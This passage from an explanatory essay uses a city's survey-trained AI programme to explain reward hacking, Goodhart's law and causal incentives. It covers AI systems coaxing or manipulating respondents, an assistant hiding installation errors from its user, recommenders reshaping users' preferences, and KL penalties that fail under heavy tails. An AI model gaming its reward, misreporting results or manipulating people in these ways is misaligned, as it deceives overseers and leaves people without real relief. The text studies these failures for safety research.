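| Person taught to expect little | Better off only if she feels less bad | Better off, unless the theory discounts wants formed in this way | Still badly off if she is hungry or ill |
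| Placebo responder | Better off if the pain feels weaker | Better off, unless she also wanted not to be misled | In less pain, but perhaps deceived, and any disease remains |
| Therapy patient | Better off if her pain or fear has eased | Better off, since she sought the change | Better off, especially if her new beliefs are true |

These theories are about well-being, which is broader than the city's target. An objective-list theorist can agree that the sedated patient has stopped suffering and still think her life has become worse. If the drug stops her suffering, it counts as relief by the city's own standard. Critics can then object that the target is too narrow, because a treatment can meet it and still do harm, as when opioids relieve pain but leave a patient dependent. If the drug only makes her too sleepy to describe her pain, or too indifferent to complain, the lower answer is gaming.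 A doctor might be able to tell which has happened, but the difference is lost if the survey records a 1 in both cases.

*Happiness* considers the objection that an AI given the narrow target of making people happy might wirehead everyone, an idea most people dislike. The chapter suggests adding other goods to the target, including autonomy, a person's freedom to shape her own life. We should then rarely conclude that imposing an experience on someone has made her life better. But the chapter also notes that such interference might lower people's happiness too, and if autonomy and happiness rule out so much, it is unclear whether the other goods on the list make any difference.

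A placebo can likewise lower reported pain with or without relieving it. A patient who takes an inert pill may feel less pain, or she may feel the same pain but report less because she thinks the pill should have worked. Only the first is relief, though she is sincere in both cases. We can't tell from either outcome whether the cause of the pain has gone, and a patient with an untreated infection needs to know that it hasn't.

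People taught to expect little are the hardest case for preference-satisfaction theories. The political theorist Jon Elster discussed them in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. He called a preference adaptive if a person comes to want less because less is available, without choosing to. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. Sen's complaint about "realistic" desires, which Deaton quoted, concerns the same people. The simplest preference theory implies that lowering a poor woman's hopes to match her circumstances is as good for her as improving the circumstances. Many defenders of the theory therefore count only the preferences she would keep if she were well informed and understood how she came to have them.

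In the cases that worried Elster and Sen, hardship lowers people's hopes, usually without anyone planning it. The city's system could lower them on purpose, because messages that reduce expectations also reduce the average answer. For a hedonist, the messages relieved part of the suffering of the woman with back pain if they ended her bitterness about the pain, but not if she merely stopped thinking it worth mentioning.

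Therapy also works by changing beliefs, so it resembles the year of messages. Suppose a patient thinks that every twinge means further damage to her spine. Her therapist explains that it does not, and she becomes less afraid and starts walking again. She asked for the treatment, the new belief is true, and she would approve of the method if someone described it to her. Skidelsky describes a worse case, in which a man taking a course in positive thinking repeats that he is getting a little better every day until the thought comes to him unprompted. He rates his happiness at 8 out of 10, although in sober moments he admits that his life is not improving. Skidelsky finds it at least plausible that the man is not really happy. A hedonist could reply that he is happy while the mantra works and unhappy in his sober moments, in which case his 8 describes only part of his week.

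### Can people be wrong about their own suffering?

There is a quick way to dismiss these puzzles. If nobody can be mistaken about their own suffering, a sincere report settles the matter, and a system that makes people sincerely report less has given them relief. Skidelsky quotes the psychologist Michael Argyle, who wrote in a textbook on happiness, "If people say they are happy then they are happy." Applied to suffering, the argument needs three premises:

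1. To suffer is to have an experience that feels bad.
2. Anyone who is having an experience that feels bad believes that she is having one.
3. A sincere report states what the speaker believes.

If a woman sincerely says that she is not suffering, then she believes that she is not. If her beliefs are consistent, she also does not believe that she is having an experience that feels bad. So she is not having one, and therefore she is not suffering. This argument rules out unnoticed suffering, though it allows that people can wrongly think they are suffering.

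Skidelsky denies the equivalent of the first premise for happiness, because he thinks happiness is an emotion and emotions involve lasting tendencies to feel and act in certain ways. In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Olga grieves for her dead fiancé but will soon be cheerful again. Skidelsky imagines that she has a sister who also loved him and will grieve for years. A week after the death, both women have felt equally bad, yet we would call only the sister deeply unhappy. *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (Haybron 2022) defends a similar view, that being happy consists largely in such tendencies, for example a readiness to be relaxed or cheerful. People often judge their own tendencies badly. If depression and grief are partly tendencies too, a person can be wrong about how badly off she is even when she judges her current feelings correctly.

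Defenders of the argument can answer that suffering, unlike happiness, is just what somebody feels. This is fairly convincing for pain, and Skidelsky himself says that nobody can doubt being in pain. The dispute is then about the second premise, that people always notice what they feel.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people can be wrong about their own current feelings. His wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He reflects sincerely and denies it. He is wrong, as he says he usually is on these occasions, because his wife reads his face better than he reads his own mind. The mistake might be explained away by saying that the anger was unconscious, so there was no feeling for him to miss, or that he was fully aware of the feeling and only misnamed it. Schwitzgebel sees no reason why every such mistake should fit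 one of these explanations. But the story doesn't prove that he felt anger without noticing it, since his face could show an irritable tendency that he was not yet feeling.

Besides anger, he gives the example of peripheral vision. Most people think they see a wide area in front of them clearly, but if they stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they have to move it almost to the centre before they can tell a jack from a queen. He acknowledges that this shows a mistake about what people can see, which may differ from a mistake about what their visual experience is like. He also grants that some judgments are too obvious to get wrong in ordinary life, such as that one is having an experience of red while looking at a bright red object in good light. But judgments about nearby objects can be just as obvious, so he does not think introspection is any more reliable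 than looking.

Schwitzgebel then imagines a malevolent neurosurgeon who makes someone judge that she is having an experience of red while suppressing the experience itself. A similar operation could make someone in pain judge that nothing hurts. This is a far-fetched reason to doubt everyday reports, but the city's reward would be just as high after such an operation as after a real cure. Messages that teach people not to attend to what they feel would be a milder version that requires no operation.

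Moods are probably the best candidates for suffering that goes unnoticed. Haybron (2007), in *Do we know how happy we are?*, argues that a mood can greatly affect the quality of someone's experience even when they cannot detect it. A resident may have been tense for months and realise it only on holiday, when the tension lifts. *The Experience and Meta-Awareness of Pleasure* draws a related distinction between having an experience and being aware of having it. When readers' minds wander, they consciously experience their daydreams but do not notice for a while that they have stopped reading. The same can presumably happen with a dull ache or a low mood. Haybron argues that serious and widespread mistakes are a real possibility, but he does not establish how common they are.

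The third premise has its own weakness when the report is a number. Even someone who could never be wrong about whether she is suffering could change how she turns suffering into numbers. The woman who reserves 10 for torture sincerely believes that her pain is a 4, and on her new scale she is right. But she used to call the same pain a 6, so the lower number is no evidence that she hurts less.

So part of the argument holds. When a person is in severe pain and paying attention to it, it is very hard to see how anyone else could know better. Her authority is weaker for moods and mild discomforts, weaker still for how she felt over a whole month, and does not extend to comparisons between this year's number and last year's. In these cases, a sincere report is good evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it. Skidelsky would give what people say the same weight as their behavior and circumstances.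 When these conflict, he thinks only the details of the case can show which to trust.

According to Skidelsky, Haybron still defends happiness surveys because individual mistakes may cancel out in a large enough sample. That defence fails if the system has sent everyone the same messages, since these can push people's mistakes in the same direction. The survey might therefore be trustworthy in a city where the system doesn't influence residents' beliefs but misleading in one where it does, even if every respondent is sincere.

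Rejecting the argument also carries a risk, and Haybron notes that it raises difficult questions for political thought. Once officials accept that people can be wrong about their own suffering, they have an excuse to overrule residents who complain. A system that can mark some answers as mistakes could lower the average by discarding the high ones, so the power to correct reports would need at least as much supervision as the power to collect them.

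## Why would training lead a system to the respondents instead of to relief?

The system can learn to produce false answers even if nobody in the city wants them. Training reinforces the actions that came before a good score, whether operations or threats, and most strongly reinforces those that lowered the average answer the most.

### An illustration with two actions

Suppose, for illustration, that the system has two actions, each of which uses up a month's budget. Relief lowers the average report by 1 point because people suffer less. Coaxing, meaning sending any message that gets lower answers without easing suffering, lowers it by 2 points. Both drops are relative to a month in which the system does nothing, and the reward equals the drop.

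Each action has a weight, and the system chooses an action in proportion to its weight. Coaxing starts at 5% of actions and relief at 95%. After every round, training multiplies an action's weight by *e* (about 2.72) to the power of its reward. The weight of relief therefore grows 2.72 times and the weight of coaxing 7.39 times. After *n* rounds,

share of coaxing = 0.05*e*²ⁿ / (0.05*e*²ⁿ + 0.95*e*ⁿ).

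| Rounds of training | Share of coaxing | Average fall in the report | Average fall in suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 13% | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.51 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

According to the city's survey, the programme's effect has almost doubled, but the programme has nearly stopped helping anyone. This rule for changing the weights doesn't use the city's purpose. Whether a system that understood that purpose would refrain from coaxing respondents is a separate question.

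The result depends on the difference between the two rewards. If coaxing lowered the report by 1.1 points instead of 2, it would still take over, but the system would need 30 rounds to start choosing it more than half the time. If relief lowered the report by more than coaxing did, coaxing would die out. A city with cheap, effective treatments and residents who are hard to sway could therefore use the same survey to train a system that relieves suffering.

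The starting share matters too. If coaxing starts at exactly zero, it stays there, because zero times anything is zero. But designers rarely want a system that only repeats what it already does. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) explains that a learner sometimes has to pass over an action it knows to be good to find out whether another is better in the long run. Researchers call this exploration. The city's system needs it to discover, say, that evening appointments help people with jobs. But it may also vary the wording of its appointment reminders and accidentally send one that mentions how well the neighbours are feeling. If people then give lower answers, training makes that wording more common.

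Under the formula, an action's probability would rise from one in a million to more than one half after 14 rounds. A real system would be slower because it learns about an action only by trying it, whereas the formula updates every action in every round. A system that takes one action a month would probably never try something so rare, but one that sends a million messages a month probably would.

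### Two paths to the reward

The city's problem can also be drawn as a graph in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another:

action → suffering → report → reward

action → report

The designers had only the upper line in mind. The lower line represents every way the system can change an answer without changing the suffering behind it. That line is clearer with the gap *g* between report and suffering shown as a separate step: action → gap → report.

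Graphs like this are called causal influence diagrams. They mark one variable as the system's decision and another as its utility, the quantity its training raises. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses them to find which variables a system may have an incentive to observe and which to control, so that designers know what needs extra protection.

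Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined when a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X*, meaning that controlling *X* is a means to a higher score. Their test starts with a policy that gets the highest possible expected utility. It then changes *X* to the value it would have had if the system had acted differently, and lets that change affect the utility only through *X*. The system has the incentive if the expected utility changes for every such optimal policy. They proved that a graph allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to *X* and from *X* to the utility.

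In the city, suffering lies on such a chain, which gives the system its only reason to relieve it. The gap lies on one too, but only because of the direct arrow from action to report. Without that arrow, residents might still misremember their month or exaggerate in the hope of a new clinic, but the system would have no way to exploit these errors. Fine weather on survey day may also improve the answers, but no arrow runs from the system's actions to the weather. Moving appointments may change the traffic near a hospital, but if traffic doesn't affect the answers, the change is a side effect that the system has no incentive to bring about.

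Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. It might learn to show posts that stir strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. They suggest instead rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer affects the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same reasoning to what it calls delicate state, meaning parts of the world that a system should have no reason to control. Rewarding predicted clicks works only if the model accurately predicts what the user would click with their original opinions. In the city example, a model fitted to answers that the system had already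 coaxed would reward coaxing again.

The graph cannot show how strong an incentive is. It looks the same whether coaxing lowers the report by 2 points or by a hundredth of a point, so it shows that the system could gain from gaming, but not whether it would gain more than from relief. The designers also have to know which arrows exist. A city that thought its messages were purely informative would leave out the direct arrow and find nothing wrong.

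### What the evaluator cannot see

The coaxed answers earn a reward because whoever relies on them doesn't know how the system got them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, software infers a reward from their choices, and training adjusts the system to earn more of that reward. The paper assumes that these people see only part of what matters and fill in the rest with what they believe, whereas earlier theory assumed that they see all of it.

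Write *G* for the true value of what happened and *G*_obs for the value the evaluator expects, given what she saw. Then

overestimation error = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*)

underestimation error = max(0, *G* − *G*_obs).

If people compare behaviour by what they believe happened, training raises the average of *G*_obs rather than the average of *G*. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower but it actually performs worse.

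Suppose a city official judges the system only by the survey and takes the answers at face value. Suffering starts at 6, and the value of a state is the negative of its suffering. Relief lowers both actual and reported suffering to 5, so the official correctly believes the value is −5. Coaxing leaves suffering at 6 but lowers the reported figure to 4. The official then believes the value is −4 when it is −6, an overestimate of 2, and concludes that coaxing is the better policy. Coaxing therefore shows deceptive inflation relative to relief. This holds even if the system openly threatens respondents, because it is the official who holds the false belief.

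Overjustification is less obvious. Suppose good treatment brings suffering down to 4, but patients have forgotten how bad things were and report 5. The system moves part of the budget from treatment to long appointments in which nurses show patients charts of their progress. Suffering rises to 4.5, which patients now report accurately. The score has improved from 5 to 4.5, but patients are worse off than when the money went to treatment.

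Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same observations. They prove that if a policy looks best to the evaluator but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look best to the evaluator.

One example is an assistant that installs two pieces of software while the user sees only a log. If the second installation fails, an error message appears, but the assistant can give the command in a form that suppresses errors. A success still shows up in the log, while a hidden failure looks the same as no attempt. If the user thinks a skipped step is more likely than a hidden failure, she marks the assistant down less than she would for a visible error, so hiding errors becomes the best policy. If she is suspicious enough, hiding errors no longer gives the assistant an advantage. In simulations,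 the learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

The evaluator's accuracy therefore depends heavily on what she knows about the policy. Lang and colleagues note that if she knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average even if she observed nothing. An official who knew that every resident had received a threat would not take a 4 at face value. Lang and colleagues also tried building the evaluator's limited view into the training. In three of four small tests, this produced the best policy where ordinary training had not. In the fourth, modeling her beliefs correctly was not enough, because her choices did not contain enough information to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

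### Longer horizons

So far, each action has affected only one month's answers. Some ways of influencing people take longer to work and have longer-lasting effects. Whether training reinforces them depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead training counts an action's consequences.

Suppose, for illustration, that the messages teaching residents to keep a 10 for torture have no effect for six months, then keep the average report 2 points lower than it would otherwise be. Relief keeps it 1 point lower from the start. If the system is rewarded for each month's reduction, then over *T* months (*T* ≥ 6) relief earns *T* points and the messages earn 2(*T* − 6). These totals are equal at 12 months, so a system that plans a year ahead gains nothing by choosing the messages over relief. Over two years, however, the messages earn 36 points and relief earns 24.

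*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this argument. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function. The paper lets the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the system's actions change that state. It says a system influences someone if it makes their state of mind develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

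In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure +100. The total is 0 after two exposures and positive from the third onwards, so a system that looks three or more steps ahead does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified case with two possible states of mind, no chance events and no way to return to the first state. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than any policy could achieve without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change.

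A short horizon is not always safer. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later makes users trust the recommendations less. A system trained only on immediate clicks will recommend it, while one trained over a longer horizon will learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons. In the city, a long horizon would likewise discourage a threat that residents soon realise is empty, but it would favour lasting changes in how they use the scale.

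Designers may also have less control over the horizon than they think. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they will later receive, for example by driving some users away or altering what the others like. The paper calls an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score, and revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour with enough training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. A recommender that learns only from the next click gets no credit for how its choices affect next month's users, so its incentive to change them can stay hidden.

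The researchers tested this with a small game in which a program repeatedly cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point immediately and raises it by one point at the next step. Programs that learned only from immediate reward almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Each copy still learned only from immediate reward, but large populations often learned to cooperate because selection favoured copies that had raised their later scores by cooperating.

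A longer effective horizon explained only part of the result. The same thing sometimes happened when selection followed every step, and a simple learner without any selection also failed the test in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues think a program that mostly repeats its last action can learn to associate cooperating now with the benefits of having cooperated before.

The researchers also simulated a news service in which the articles people see change both their interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests and the mix of users shift faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, it caused more change than ordinary training only if they were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit their influence on users. The researchers built this influence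 into the simulation, so the results show what selection can do with it but don't measure how strong it is among real readers.

This could happen without any change to the city's reward. Suppose the city trains a separate version of the system in each district, using only that month's answers. At the end of the year, it copies the version from the district with the lowest reported suffering to all the others. If that version happened to teach people in the spring to reserve a rating of 10 for torture, the city would be spreading it to the whole population.

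*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) describes a similar danger, in which an assistant trained on users' total satisfaction may lead them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its merits, an action gets no extra reward for changing their preferences later. Actions that change users' preferences can still occur, but training doesn't favour them for that effect.

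### Whose standards should count?

Residents rate their suffering each month by the standards they have that month, so the system can increase its reward by changing those standards. An alternative is to score every month by the standards residents had at the start. If the city could convert the woman's 4 back into the 6 she would once have given, the system would get no reward for sending the messages about torture.

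But some changes are improvements. If a patient has learned in therapy that a twinge does not mean further damage, using her original standards would mean judging her progress by fears she used to have. Original standards can also give a system a reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but will dislike the life once he has it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

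They compare eight ways of choosing whose standards count, including people's final standards and the standards they would have had if the system had done nothing. Each either rewards some influence that people might reasonably object to or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. For the city, fixing the scale would remove one incentive for gaming, but someone would still have to decide which changes in residents' outlook the system may cause.

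### Does the system have to want a high score?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward changes a system during training, but the trained system need not value reward or try to get more of it. On this view, a system rewarded for low answers need not want them or look for ways to get them. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza.

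He is right that the one does not follow from the other, and the example with two actions shows why. After six rounds, that policy consists of two shares, 95.5% and 4.5%, and contains no representation of reward. If the city abolished the survey and stopped training, the policy would go on coaxing just as often, even though doing so could no longer raise its score. A system that sought low answers for their own sake would have to detect that the answers had stopped and change its behavior.

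If we accept this objection, we can't assume that a system trained on survey answers will look for every way to lower reported suffering. If it has never edited the database, training has never reinforced doing so, and nothing else in its training need have given it a reason to start. The results about causal incentives also concern the best possible policies, and a trained policy may fall well short of those. But the objection doesn't make coaxing respondents any less likely once the system has tried it and scored well. Training can reinforce gaming even if no part of the system seeks it, and residents get no more relief than if the system had planned it.

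The objection also has a limited range. According to a note added in 2023, the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy towards the actions that brought more reward, without using a model of the world to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward really is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the dispute.

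For the city, the difference matters most if the system plans. Suppose it uses a model of how residents answer to compare thousands of possible messages, then sends the one with the lowest predicted average. It might then choose a coaxing message in its first month, before any survey has rewarded one. A starting share of zero would no longer protect residents, because the system can find such a message by searching the model, without having sent one before.

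## How far can a proxy be pushed before it fails?

A system that searches thousands of messages for the one predicted to produce the lowest reported suffering optimises the survey score much harder than a system that chooses between two programmes. How far the score can be optimised before it fails as a proxy depends on what makes reported suffering differ from actual suffering.

### Four kinds of failure

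*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts proxy failures into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from luck. Suppose the city tries a different programme in each of a hundred districts and keeps the one with the largest fall in reported suffering. That programme probably works better than most, but its district probably also had good weather on survey day or an unusually cheerful sample. Write *v* for the true fall in suffering, *z* for the luck, and *p* = *v* + *z* for the fall that the survey shows. Suppose that *v* and *z* are independent and that each follows a bell curve centred on zero. The average true fall among programmes with a reading of *p* is then

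E[*v* | *p*] = *p* × Var(*v*) / (Var(*v*) + Var(*z*)),

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads. The formula holds because, for bell curves, the best prediction of *v* is *p* times the covariance of *v* and *p* (a measure of how far they move together), divided by the variance of *p*. Since *v* and *z* are independent, that covariance is Var(*v*), and the variance of *p* is Var(*v*) + Var(*z*). If relief and luck have equal variances, the fraction is one half, and a reading of 4 implies a true fall of 2.

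This kind of failure affects every inexact measure, but it is also the mildest kind. A reading of 5 implies a true fall of 2.5, so the city still does best by keeping the programme with the highest reading. It should expect half the improvement the survey shows.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose that in the old surveys, districts with lower average reported suffering really did suffer less, but no district averaged below 4. If the system lowers a district's average to 1, the old data can't show whether the relationship still holds, and the system may have lowered it by handing out sedatives. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for.

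Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy by some means other than changing the target quantity. A teacher who alters pupils' grades does not improve their learning, and the coaching policy likewise changes survey answers without relieving suffering. The system can also act on a step between suffering and the survey, such as residents' memory of the month, by making only the last few days pleasant.

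Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The city would make the same mistake if it paid clinics for every patient whose answer fell by 3 points, because a clinic could earn more by encouraging new patients to answer 9 on their first visit. It is less clear whether the AI system itself can be an adversary. A policy that only repeats messages that scored well need not have any goals, so its failure is better described as causal. A system that plans around how officials will read the figures is closer to an adversary.

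### Dividing effort between relief and persuasion

Causal failure can grow gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that suffering starts at 6 and the system has 10 units of effort, of which it spends *x* on relief and *y* on persuasion. Relief lowers suffering by 0.5√*x*. Persuasion lowers only the report, by *k*√*y*, where *k* stands for how easily residents give way. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Then

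suffering = 6 − 0.5√*x*

report = 6 − 0.5√*x* − *k*√*y*.

The system gets its best score when one more unit of effort would lower the report equally in either use. A little more relief lowers it at a rate of 0.25/√*x*, and a little more persuasion at a rate of 0.5*k*/√*y*. Setting these equal gives *y* = 4*k*²*x*, and since *x* + *y* = 10,

*x* = 2.5 / (0.25 + *k*²).

| Ease of persuasion, *k* | Effort on relief | Effort on persuasion | Reported suffering | True suffering |
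|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.42 | 4.42 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.76 | 4.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2.46 | 5.29 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 5.50 |

As persuasion becomes easier, the programme relieves less suffering even though its reported results improve. In the last row, the average reported to the city is 1, but the true average is 5.5.

A bigger budget would still help residents, because the system divides any budget in the same proportions. But when *k* is 1.5, only a tenth of the budget goes to relief, so the city would need 100 units of effort to get the relief that 10 units produce when persuasion doesn't work. In this model, the harm comes from more effective persuasion rather than more effort. In practice, the two are hard to separate, because a system that tries more messages will probably find more effective ones.

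Whether residents are worse off depends on what the system replaced. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Optimising the proxy counts as hacking if it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. If the city used to spend all 10 units on clinics, suffering was 4.42, and every row below the first is reward hacking. If it had no programme before, suffering was 6 and none of the rows is reward hacking, although at least half of the reported improvement in the last three is false.

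### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail when every answer is accurate. Suppose only adults fill in the survey, although the city cares about its children too. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse proxies with this kind of omission. They describe the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. The true value of the world depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them.

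They prove that if optimising the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest value. If one were still above its lowest value, the system could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising. In the city, the system would keep moving money out of the children's clinics until none was left, provided that any extra money, however little, always improved the adults' answers.

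To show that the true value falls as well, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that an optimiser cannot keep trading one feature for another forever while staying within the budget and above a given level of true value. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the true value down to any given level, as long as some omitted feature can fall far enough.

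The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because omitted features may not have far to fall. In Neth's example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below zero, and the budget requires that 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is worse for a world that started with 3 units of each, whose total falls from 6 to 4.25, but slightly better for a world that started with 2 of each, whose total rises from 4.

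Compactness is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level, and proxies can fail under those measures too. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. This seems reasonable for the city, where closing every children's clinic would make things worse however comfortable the adults became. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually do harm, but the proof doesn't establish how soon, and the city might stop maximising it long before then.

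Maximising an incomplete proxy sometimes does no harm. Suppose the survey leaves out the appearance of the waiting rooms, which residents care about, but money spent on treatment always does twice as much good as money spent on the waiting rooms. A system that moves money from the waiting rooms to treatment then raises both the proxy and the true value, even though the rooms get shabby. Neth gives an abstract example with this structure. The omission does harm only if the best use of the budget would have included some spending on what the survey leaves out.

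### Can any proxy be safe?

A proxy that no system could exploit would help. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that this requirement is very demanding.

Suppose a city can offer patients no treatment, an exercise class or surgery, which lower their suffering by 0, 1 and 2 points. A survey that records only whether patients improved scores these options 0, 1 and 1. If the city gives everyone the same option, this proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

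Now suppose the system can choose each patient's treatment at random. If it gives surgery to 60% of patients and nothing to the rest, suffering falls by 1.2 points on average and the proxy is 0.6. If it then switches everyone to the exercise class, the proxy rises to 1, but suffering falls by only 1 point on average. The survey has become hackable, although its questions and the treatments haven't changed.

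Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can choose any policy, including random mixtures, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result and corrects a second theorem, which covers systems that may choose only from a finite set of policies. Apart from some degenerate cases, there is always an unhackable proxy for such a set that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A city could therefore make its survey safer by limiting what the system may do, but the theorem doesn't show how to find the right questions.

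The definition is also strict, because a single bad switch between policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never make that switch. In the example, giving everyone surgery gets the highest proxy score and is also the best policy. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that a good survey will fail in practice.

### Rare but very large errors

The formula for regressional failure assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so very large ones almost never occur. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. For example, a rumour that the city will cut the benefits of anyone who answers above 2 might change the answers more than any clinic could.

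El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome of optimising a proxy can depend on how its errors are distributed. They keep only the options with the highest readings and make the selection increasingly strict. If the true value and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, the correlation between reading and true value among the remaining options fades extremely slowly. If the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the average true value rises at first and then drops sharply. A fairly high reading is hard to get without some true value. An enormous reading almost always comes from an enormous error, which can happen to good and bad options alike, so very strict selection is hardly better than choosing at random.

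They give a rough rule for how strict the selection can safely be when errors are of this kind. If the correlation between the reading and the true value is 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. For comparison, the correlation between remembered discomfort and average pain in the colonoscopy trial was 0.56.

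These results assume that the error is independent of the true value. That is doubtful in the city, because money that the system spends on persuasion is no longer available for relief, so large errors will tend to come with little relief. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For bell curves, the fraction of the reading that reflects true value becomes

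(Var(*v*) + Cov(*v*, *z*)) / (Var(*v*) + Var(*z*) + 2 Cov(*v*, *z*)),

where Cov is the covariance. They call the result benign if relief varies more than the error, because the true value then keeps rising with the reading. If the error varies more, the fraction can turn negative. For example, if relief has a variance of 1, the error a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. A reading of 4, which earlier implied that suffering had fallen by 2 points, now implies that it has risen by 1. Harm therefore doesn't require heavy tails, though Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which optimisation drives the true value to its minimum.

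In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often try to limit the damage by keeping the trained system close to the one they started with. They subtract a penalty from the reward based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL = Σ *P*(*o*) log (*P*(*o*) / *Q*(*o*)),

where *Q*(*o*) is the original system's probability of producing an output *o*, and *P*(*o*) is the trained system's.

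*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original system gets a reward of 10,000 or more only once in a trillion outputs. A policy that gets such a reward once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 10, while its KL divergence from the original is only 0.02. If the tail were exponential, and so lighter, the original probability would be *e* to the power of −10,000, and the same change would produce a divergence of about 10. The paper shows that with heavy tails, the reward can grow without limit while the true value ends up no higher than the original system's. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit.

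Kwa and colleagues also tested two publicly available reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search found texts with unusually high scores, but the original system was very unlikely to produce them. Using the best one 1% of the time would therefore mean a KL divergence of about 13, for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. They caution that their search covered only a small part of all possible texts, and that the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of the true value.

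The city's survey is partly protected because its scale stops at 0, so no answer can be wrong by more than 10 points. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. But within those bounds, the system can still shift its effort from relief to persuasion, as the table of effort shows.

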